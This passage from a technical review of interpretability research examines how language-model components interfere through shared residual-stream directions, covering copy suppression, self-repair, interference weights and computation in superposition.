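They then reduced the head to the proposed mechanism by keeping its outputs only from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the negative part along each token's own output vector. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predicted probabilities. Restricting only the direction preserved 81.1 percent. Because the measure covers the whole vocabulary, this is good evidence that the head writes mainly along the output vector of the token it suppresses, not along another direction that happens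 to overlap with it. About a fifth of the effect remains unexplained.

The same write can be harmful in particular cases. In one task, the model reads a sentence about John and Mary that stops just before naming the person Mary gave some milk to. Three name mover heads copy "John", the correct answer, and the suppressing head pushes its logit back down, though not enough to change the top prediction. The suppressing head may also improve calibration. Removing its direct effect takes GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

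McDougall and colleagues suggested that such heads may form in response to naive copying, and that the order of events in training could test this. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) runs that test in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Writing the repeated name was already harming predictions early in training, before the heads that suppress it developed that role. The copying explanation predicts this order, but the order does not prove that copying caused the suppression.

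Some suppression is not a response to an earlier write. In the small transformer of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. Training must have coordinated them. The copying head largely determines the result, and the suppressing head adjusts it slightly.

Heads in larger and more recent models also suppress answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help replace an answer when the prompt negates the original statement. Restoring their outputs to the values they had without the negation shifted the normalised gap between the two answers by 21.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for random sets of heads. The contrast was weaker in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the shifts were 29.5 and 12.0 percent. These tests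 restored each head's whole output, so they do not show whether the heads write along the answers' own output vectors.

Attention heads can also rule out options by suppressing them. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds heads in a Sudoku-trained transformer that each cover one row, column or box. If a column already contains a digit, a head for that column lowers the logits for placing the digit there again. When several of these heads act together, a move keeps a high score only if none of them suppresses it.

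### Erasing earlier writes

The copy-suppressing head lowers a prediction, while other components remove an earlier component's output from the stream altogether. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and MLPs might remove outputs to free up space, and called this memory management.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found later attention heads removing an earlier head's output in a language model with four layers and 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later vector a, using the projection ratio a·b/|b|². The ratio is 1 if the output remains in full and 0 if nothing along b remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to about 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and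 together removed a median of 91 percent of the output.

The erasing heads depend on the original write. When Janiak and colleagues hid it from the part of the erasing heads that determines what they copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The cancellation also lies along the first head's whole output vector, not only one token's readout, so it is strong evidence of opposing writes along the same direction. The erasing heads may also write other things, so one could isolate the part of their output that changes when the original write is hidden and measure its angle with b.

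Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading. For a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the method attributed a large share of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to the first-layer head. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changed that share, so the preference could not have come from the head's use of the prompt. The head's output happened to overlap with the difference between the two words' output vectors, and later heads removed most of it. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the head's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model, and did not test whether clearing this space benefits later layers.

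### Self-repair

Removing a component can do less damage than its direct contribution suggests if later components cancel or duplicate earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues observed this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, those changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

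Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer contributing more than before. The rest came from MLPs lowering the top prediction less than they had. For example, if an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and an MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the attention layer also stops the MLP from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This kind of repair can be explained without a backup mechanism. An earlier theory held that models learn backups because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

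Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual heads and to text from the models' training data. Repair was widespread in later layers, but incomplete and inconsistent. The same head could be repaired almost fully on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the correct logit even rose after the head was removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair by subtracting less from the correct logit. Which neurons did this varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16 percent of cases.

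Some of the repair comes from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after, and no other component reacts, the correct logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

where Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A shift of 2 percent in the normalisation factor has made up for 38 percent of the head's contribution.

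Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the share on each token to between 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Normalisation certainly offsets some of the direct effect, because this also happens for heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no other component can respond.

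In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues separated two other sources of repair. When they removed the three name movers in the "John and Mary" task, two suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39 percent of the repair by later components. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the names once the name movers no longer copy them. Changing the name movers' output only along the output vector for "John" had little effect on most backup heads, so these heads must read other directions. The measured repair doesn't show which directions the backup heads write along, because it covers only the difference between two logits, but the projection test used on the suppressing head could show this.

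Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers reduce whatever error remains in the draft answer in the stream, so a later head does a task if an earlier one has not. Some heads do contribute less when the researchers add the head's output to its input in advance. But later layers do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that perform basic operations, such as copying information from the previous token, so this hypothesis can explain only part of the effect.

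Self-repair also makes it harder to tell whether interference between features matters in a language model. If removing an overlap barely changes the predictions, the overlap may be unimportant, or later components and normalisation may have compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed during such experiments, and replacing a component's outputs with its outputs on other text instead of zeros, because zeros change the norm of the residual stream most.

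## Interference in the weights between components

Interference also affects the connections between components, which makes a model's weights hard to interpret even for someone who knows all its features. Suppose an early component writes feature s along the direction w_s, and a later component reads the stream along v_t to calculate feature t. Each unit of s then changes the input to t by

V_ts = v_t·w_s

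The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the product of the vector s uses to write to the residual stream and the vector t uses to read from it. For whole components, it is the product of the corresponding matrices. The model does not store virtual weights, and apart from scaling by normalisation, they are the same for every text. Some have a function, such as letting a feature for the Colosseum activate one for Italy. Others are by-products of overlapping directions, and researchers call them interference weights.

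### More connections than the stream can set

If a model writes d features and later reads d features, the d² virtual weights between them all pass through the residual stream's m dimensions. The matrix of virtual weights therefore has rank at most m, and m(2d − m) numbers are enough to specify it. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, 520 million numbers determine 4.3 billion virtual weights. Training cannot set each weight independently, so setting one to a useful value changes others.

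Chris Olah of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described this as weight superposition in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). He starts from ideal weights, the ones a model would use if every feature had its own dimension. Squeezing them into fewer dimensions makes them overlap. If source features have directions w and target features have directions u, the ideal weight from i to j leaks into the virtual weight from k to l in proportion to

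(w_i·w_k)(u_j·u_l)

For example, if source directions i and k have a cosine of 0.3 and target directions j and l have a cosine of 0.5, an ideal weight of 2 from i to j adds 0.3 to the weight from k to l, even if k and l are unrelated. If k should activate l anyway, this leak supplies part of the weight needed. Olah noted that this constructive interference can be helpful, although he thought at the time that interference between features was always harmful. The Bag-of-Words experiments later contradicted that view.

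A virtual weight exists whether or not its two features are ever active together. If they never are, the weight has no effect on the training loss, so minimizing the loss does not keep it small. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in an 18-layer research model. They estimated its features with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. They then looked at all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

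Those features might still occur together in text outside the sample, so this evidence is only suggestive. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because a feature that strongly suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out the unused connections by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its features occur together:

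V_ts × E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and E is the average over the text. The result is zero for features that never occur together. With this measure, the game feature's strongest connections became much easier to interpret. But it also promoted some extremely small virtual weights because their features often occur together, and it works poorly for suppression. Restricting the analysis to features active on addition problems also worked, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

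Some weights are informative even without filtering. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that known interactions between attention heads in different layers of a language model can be predicted from the weight matrices alone.

### A circuit with a known answer

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, where the correct connections are known. Their version represents 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, in 20 dimensions. They treated it as a small circuit that should copy each feature to its own output, with WᵀW as the matrix of virtual weights. Ideally, the 100 diagonal entries of this matrix would be one and the other 9,900 would be zero, so any nonzero entry off the diagonal is interference.

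Olah and colleagues compare two definitions of interference. The first is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if deleting it alone does not raise the loss. These definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network has learned 0.6, the interference is −0.4 under the first definition, but the weight is not interference under the second, because deleting it raises the loss. The second definition is more practical for language models because nobody knows their ideal weights.

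In the copying network, the intended weights could be told apart from the interference weights by their effect on the loss. They could also be told apart by comparing the network with a second one trained from a different random start. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Copying is an easy case because the intended weights tend to be the large ones. Olah and colleagues therefore trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to imitate a sparse random circuit, in which only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections should exist. Here intended and accidental weights overlapped in size, as they appear to in language models. Substitutes for the loss test that need less compute, such as a weight's size or its average effect on its target, can miss many real weights. They looked more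 promising when Olah and colleagues measured how much loss the selected weights prevented, since some real weights matter far more than others.

A third network had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This fits the explanation for the unused connections in the 18-layer model, which is that a network can put its worst overlaps where they don't hurt its performance.

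Treating the compressed weights as the sum of the ideal weights does not always recover the ideal weights, as a simple example by Olah and colleagues shows. In the example, a network has to double two features that share one dimension in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles whichever feature is active, but adding the two ideal weights according to Olah's earlier formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the correct weight.

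### Expanding a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss test to a transformer trained on about 98 million tokens of ordinary English text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

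The model has no normalisation and no biases, so every path between two nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features, then multiplied out every path. The 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Virtual weights, millions |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → logits | 21.0 |
| Current token or position → MLP features | 21.0 |
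| MLP features → logits | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position → logits, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position → MLP features, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions → attention scores, in four heads | 104.9 |

This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model makes the same predictions as the original if the transcoder's error is added back for each token. The measurements below do not cover that error.

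### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

The vector a lists how much the weight contributes to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The unit is the nat, the same unit as the loss. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

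effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability of token j. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.002. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02, ten times as much for a quarter of the push.

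Effectiveness has no sign. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for weights that improve the predictions and negative for harmful ones. For weights that affect a single logit, Turner and colleagues derive an exact formula:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^{−sw})) + sw · 1(j is the next token)]

The last factor is 1 when token j comes next and 0 otherwise. In the second example, removing the weight lowers the token's probability from 20 to about 13 percent. That raises the loss by 0.42 when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.08 when it does not, so the weight is helpful if the token comes next more than 16 percent of the time. Most weights similarly help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens to calculate the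 effectiveness of all the virtual weights, but estimated helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

This method counts a virtual weight as interference only if it is ineffective or harmful. It therefore counts an accidental overlap that lowers the loss as a real weight, and cannot detect helpful interference of the kind in the Bag-of-Words network.

### The largest weight from "IN"

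One academic title in the training text contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in capitals. After the token "IN" in this word, the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position favours " Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

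The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the logits promotes "utions". This continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so by the formula for helpfulness, any effect the weight has on predictions makes them worse. In practice it has little effect because other paths push the logit for "utions" down, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top weights also led to plausible continuations in capitals.

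This is the clearest known case of an interference weight in a trained transformer. It joins an input token to an output token, so it can't be an artefact of a badly estimated feature. Turner and colleagues attribute it to weight superposition, arguing that nothing would make the weight large if training could set it directly. That is plausible, but the training loss was still falling when they stopped, so some harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. Training the same model for longer, and at several widths, would show how much of the harm comes from a lack of dimensions.

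Some large virtual weights are misleading, but others are helpful. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text are all helpful, promoting the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

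Another feature responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, where its effect is almost exactly opposite. The two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, at most about 30 percent of what the feature needs to activate. Someone who looked at only one of these two large sets of weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention gives these tokens about as much positive input as it gives line breaks, and the negative weights stop the feature from activating on them.

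### How many weights matter

The same relationship between effectiveness and helpfulness holds across the model. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those of medium effectiveness were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect training to produce this pattern, because correcting a harmful weight lowers the loss much more when its effect is large than when it is tiny.

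Many weights can go. The table shows how much the loss on new text rose when Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights:

| Share kept | Weights kept, millions | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing 70 percent of the weights reduces that improvement by about 0.2 percent. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones harmed the predictions far more. Keeping only 1 percent of the weights, which is about as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse even when the weights were selected by effectiveness.

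A better score would probably not make the model much sparser. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, 12.7 percent were dead, and most of the rest were slightly harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. Still, tens of percent of the weights were helpful beyond statistical doubt, or tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

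The benefit is much more concentrated than those percentages suggest. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of the weights would account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent for 99 percent. But 2.43 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. A description that large might still be useful if each weight were easy to interpret. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

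In the sample, the effects of the harmful weights add up to about a thirteenth of those of the helpful weights. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harmful ones would add roughly 0.5 nats to the loss. The same caveat about adding effects applies, and a few unusually large weights could also distort the sample. This loss could not be removed by deleting only the harmful weights, because they are products of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights also depend on.

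### The search for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is the choice of basis, the set of units whose connections one tries to interpret. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose 500 tokens usually end a word and 1,000 usually begin one. Connecting every ending to every beginning takes 500,000 weights, but connecting them through a single unit for "a new word starts here" takes only 1,500. Every weight in the first description may be helpful, and filtering weights one at a time would not reveal the simpler version. Turner and colleagues have not found such a basis for their model, so this explanation of why the model looks dense remains a conjecture.

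Several groups have argued for using the MLP's own neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a neuron's behavior is usually easy to describe and predict. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

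Larger models are not necessarily simpler in the neuron basis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Analyzing neurons would not remove the bottleneck in the stream either. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because doing both would cause too much interference. Even if that is right, the neurons still have to communicate through the compressed stream. In the model of Turner and colleagues, 1,024 neurons and 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, and the weight from "IN" to "utions"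 does not involve the MLP. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead split the parameters themselves into simpler parts in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between those parts, since the parts also interact through the stream.

One could also train models to have few connections from the start. Turner and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues, who forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero and got circuits that were easier to interpret, though the models were somewhat less capable. They also cite Drori's replication, which found that such circuits can misrepresent what the model computes. Anthropic's interpretability team has put less emphasis on decomposing whole models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards research that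 could help with safety work within about 18 months.

### From one layer to many

Measuring virtual weights this thoroughly is feasible only in a very small model. Ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs, too many to test each pair's effect on the loss. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing effectiveness with scores based on how often features occur together, which take less computation and gave similar results in their model. The units they studied are also imperfect, because some of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things and the attention heads probably each do several jobs.

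Normalisation would also invalidate the exact formula for helpfulness, because removing one weight would change the normalisation factor and therefore the effect of every other weight. The proportions of helpful and harmful weights may also differ in deeper models, where later layers could remove interference before it affects the output. In a single-layer model, other paths can only outweigh the interference that reaches the logits.

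## Whether models correct interference while they compute

In a deep transformer, interference in one layer's output becomes part of the next layer's input, where it can grow. Suppose a layer must check whether two features are both present. If their readouts x and y are always 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute this exactly as ReLU(x + y − 1). If interference shifts each readout by 0.01, the result can be off by 0.02. A second layer that combines two such results can be off by 0.04, and after six layers the error can reach 0.64, enough to make an absent feature look present. A model that only stores features avoids this problem because interference affects each readout just once.

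A layer computes in superposition if it calculates more nonlinear functions of its input features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an early example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network that learned to output the absolute value of each feature. Separate circuits would need two ReLU neurons per feature, one for each sign, but the network shared neurons between features when features were sparse. In one pattern, a feature raises an unrelated output through one neuron, while a second neuron lowers that output enough to make the total negative. This turns harmful constructive interference into destructive interference, which a final ReLU removes by setting the output to zero.

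### Computing every pair with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the limits of such sharing. In its universal AND problem, the input is d features with values of 0 or 1, at most k of which are active, and a layer of m neurons must compute whether both features in each pair are active. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the obvious solution of one neuron per pair needs 499,500 neurons.

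Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for a pair is the average output of the neurons connected to both features. Suppose 50 neurons are connected to both A and B, and two of these are also connected to C. If A and B are active, all 50 neurons output 1 and the readout is 1. If A and C are active, the two neurons connected to all three features output 1 and the others output 0, so the readout for A and B is 0.04 instead of 0. If all three are active, those two neurons output 2 and the other 48 output 1, so the readout is 1.04.

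Interference in this construction never lowers a readout, because the neurons' outputs and the readout weights are never negative. It becomes small in wide layers because a neuron is connected to a given feature with probability (log d)²/√m, which is also the expected share of a pair's neurons connected to a given third feature. If each feature has its own input coordinate, the width needed for an error below ε grows only as a power of log d, divided by ε². If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √d/ε².

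These results require binary features and a fixed limit on how many are active, and they describe growth rates more than usable sizes. The first bound contains the eighth power of log d. Using base-2 logarithms, Shi and colleagues calculate that this is about 25 billion for a million features.

### Rounding between layers

To chain such layers, a network has to keep its readouts close to 0 for absent features and close to 1 for present ones. A threshold that separates the two is not enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable this way while no MLP layer makes their AND separable, because the gap between present and absent readouts can be arbitrarily small.

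They therefore insert correction layers, which rewrite the features in a cleaner form. Each feature gets a random code that assigns +1 or −1 to a small set of coordinates. The correction layer reads every feature from the stream, writes each feature's code in proportion to its readout, and rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from eight ReLUs. If the errors on a coordinate add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely. Interference between the new codes remains, as do errors on coordinates where too many active features overlap.

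With k fixed and logarithmic factors ignored, rounding tolerates readout errors of up to about m^{1/4}/√d, and the new codes produce errors of about 1/√m. The output of one correction layer is therefore accurate enough for the next round as long as the number of features, d, is at most about m^{3/2}. For a stream with m = 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 262,000 features.

The hidden factors matter at realistic sizes. With 65,536 features, of which 16 are active, each code would use 16 of the 4,096 coordinates, and 256 features would share each coordinate. If the 256 readout errors have random signs, their typical total is 16 times a single error, so each error must be about 0.02 or less for rounding to remove the total. But 16 active features with random directions typically cause interference of 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions. The total error on a coordinate would then be about 1, three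 times what rounding can remove, even though the number of features is well within the limit of m^{3/2}.

Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to construct networks that imitate deep circuits of logical operations on d features. The networks are correct for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, provided that no more than k features are active at any stage. Their width grows roughly as d^{2/3}k², and their depth is twice that of the circuit. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

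### Why computing takes more room than storing

For a fixed number of active features, the width needed to store d features grows only with log d. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing new features can require far more width. They require a single architecture to be able to compute the AND of each pair in any ordered list of d′ feature pairs, with parameters chosen for that list.

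Their lower bound comes from counting tasks. Reordering the list alone gives d′! different tasks, so the parameters need about d′ log d′ bits to specify one. A network with a constant number of m × m weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight holds a number of bits proportional to m². The number of ANDs it can compute therefore grows at most as m²/log m, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with m. For 4,096 dimensions, m²/log₂ m is 1.4 million, but the proof does not determine the constant factor. The bound still holds if the network gives wrong answers for a fixed share, below half, of the inputs that activate one of the listed pairs.

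Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach this limit, with a width proportional to √d′ log d′. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, the answers are exact, and the networks can be chained to any depth. In the simplest case, each listed pair of features has its own channel, which is a random set of neurons. Each feature in the pair adds 1 across the channel, and a bias of −1 leaves a positive signal only when both are present. The network then averages over the channel, encodes the result again, and uses a threshold to remove the remaining interference. Features that belong to many pairs would overload these channels, so the full construction handles them separately, with a reusable code for each input as in the universal AND network.

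These constructions assume that at most two features are active. For k active features, the width grows by a factor proportional to k2^k log d. For ten active features, k2^k is already 10,240.

The universal AND network computes about d²/2 ANDs with a width of only about √d/ε² without violating the lower bound. It always computes the AND of every pair, so its parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute. The readout selects the pair, and the neuron count excludes it. Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, and that a single task may need a much smaller network.

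Both constructions use hand-chosen weights, and it is harder to establish what a trained network does. A low average error is weak evidence that a network computes in superposition. In the universal AND problem with 1,000 features, when two features are active, a network that always answers "no" gets only one of 499,500 outputs wrong, but that output is for the only pair present. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a layer that fails on most inputs even though its average error rate is below 10^{−21}. It also shows that several mechanisms can work with far fewer dimensions than features, so a small width does not establish computation in superposition either.

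Training sometimes finds parts of these constructions. In later work with Alistarh, Adler and Shavit found dedicated channels for output pairs in small trained networks. On the universal AND problem, however, *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits rather than the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues.

### Compressed computation

Interference can easily be mistaken for computation, as a dispute over one toy network shows. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features using only 50 neurons. The features entered a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, and the neurons read from the stream and wrote back to it. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. Braun and colleagues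 called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because it seemed to depend less on how sparse the inputs were.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to interference in the stream. The network's target is x + ReLU(x), and its residual connection is supposed to supply the x. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, so reading the features back gives W_EᵀW_E x, where the columns of W_E are the feature directions. The neurons therefore have to produce

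ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The extra term Mx is the negative of the interference between the features, so part of the neurons' task is to cancel that interference.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network on this target and varied M. When M was zero, the network no longer beat the baseline of 0.0833 per feature. As random values in M grew, the loss fell, reaching its lowest point at a standard deviation of around 0.03. A network trained with the mixing term returned to the baseline as soon as training continued without it, so the term does more than help training find a better solution. The directions that the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly in the half of the space that M affects most.

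The full mechanism is still unknown. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that also beat the baseline but had a higher loss than the trained network.

The same small network does appear to compute in superposition when trained on a different objective. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and the mixing term with it, then trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of their squares. Four errors of 0.5 give the same loss as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter of the loss when raised to the fourth power, so this objective favours many small errors over a few large ones.

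With squared errors, the network learned 50 of the 100 features and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and ignoring half of them would have given a loss 28 times higher. All the other exponents tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The solution resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature that activates the same number of neurons. The second feature then had the largest output in every case. A simplified version of the network, with the same sets of neurons but only three adjustable numbers for all the weights, had a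 loss 1.13 times that of the original.

This network limits interference but has no layer that corrects it. An active feature leaks into other outputs through the neurons it shares with them, and the network keeps the leakage small by making all its outputs too low. Shi and colleagues report an average response slope of about 0.81, where 1 would be correct. A second layer that used these outputs would receive both the leakage and the shrunken signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether correction layers appear in deeper trained networks.

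### Plateaus in language models

A model that corrects errors should resist small disturbances. In language models, changes to a residual stream vector often have almost no effect on later layers until they reach a certain size, after which the effect rises steeply. Researchers call the range with almost no effect an activation plateau. Hänni and colleagues regarded plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction, since other kinds of robustness could also produce them.

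Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) derived a more specific prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If a model removes interference without removing its features, it should respond more strongly to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

They took the residual stream vector a at the last token of a short text, early in the model, and rotated it by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

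a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| u

Here u is a unit vector along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a. The rotation changes the direction of a but not its length, so any effect comes from the change in direction. They then measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle for which the median movement over 30 texts exceeds a threshold.

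For each pair of directions, they measured the breaking angles α_1 and α_2 for the separate directions, then the breaking angle α for mixtures cos(φ) u_1 + sin(φ) u_2, and fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1

If p is 2, neither direction is privileged over mixtures of the two, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. With a higher p, mixtures have to go further to break the plateau. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin α has to be 2^{1/2 − 1/p} times as large as for either direction alone. This factor approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit. In that limit, each direction has an independent threshold.

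Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions come from an SAE, and MELBO directions come from a search for directions that change later layers as much as possible. The controls were random directions, principal components of the activations, and average differences between unrelated texts. The last column of the table converts each mean exponent into the extra distance for an even mixture.

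| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra sin α for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions differ clearly from the controls, but the interval for MELBO overlaps with those of all the controls. The strictest control uses differences between unrelated texts, which have the same general statistics as the contrastive directions and differ only in lacking a shared concept.

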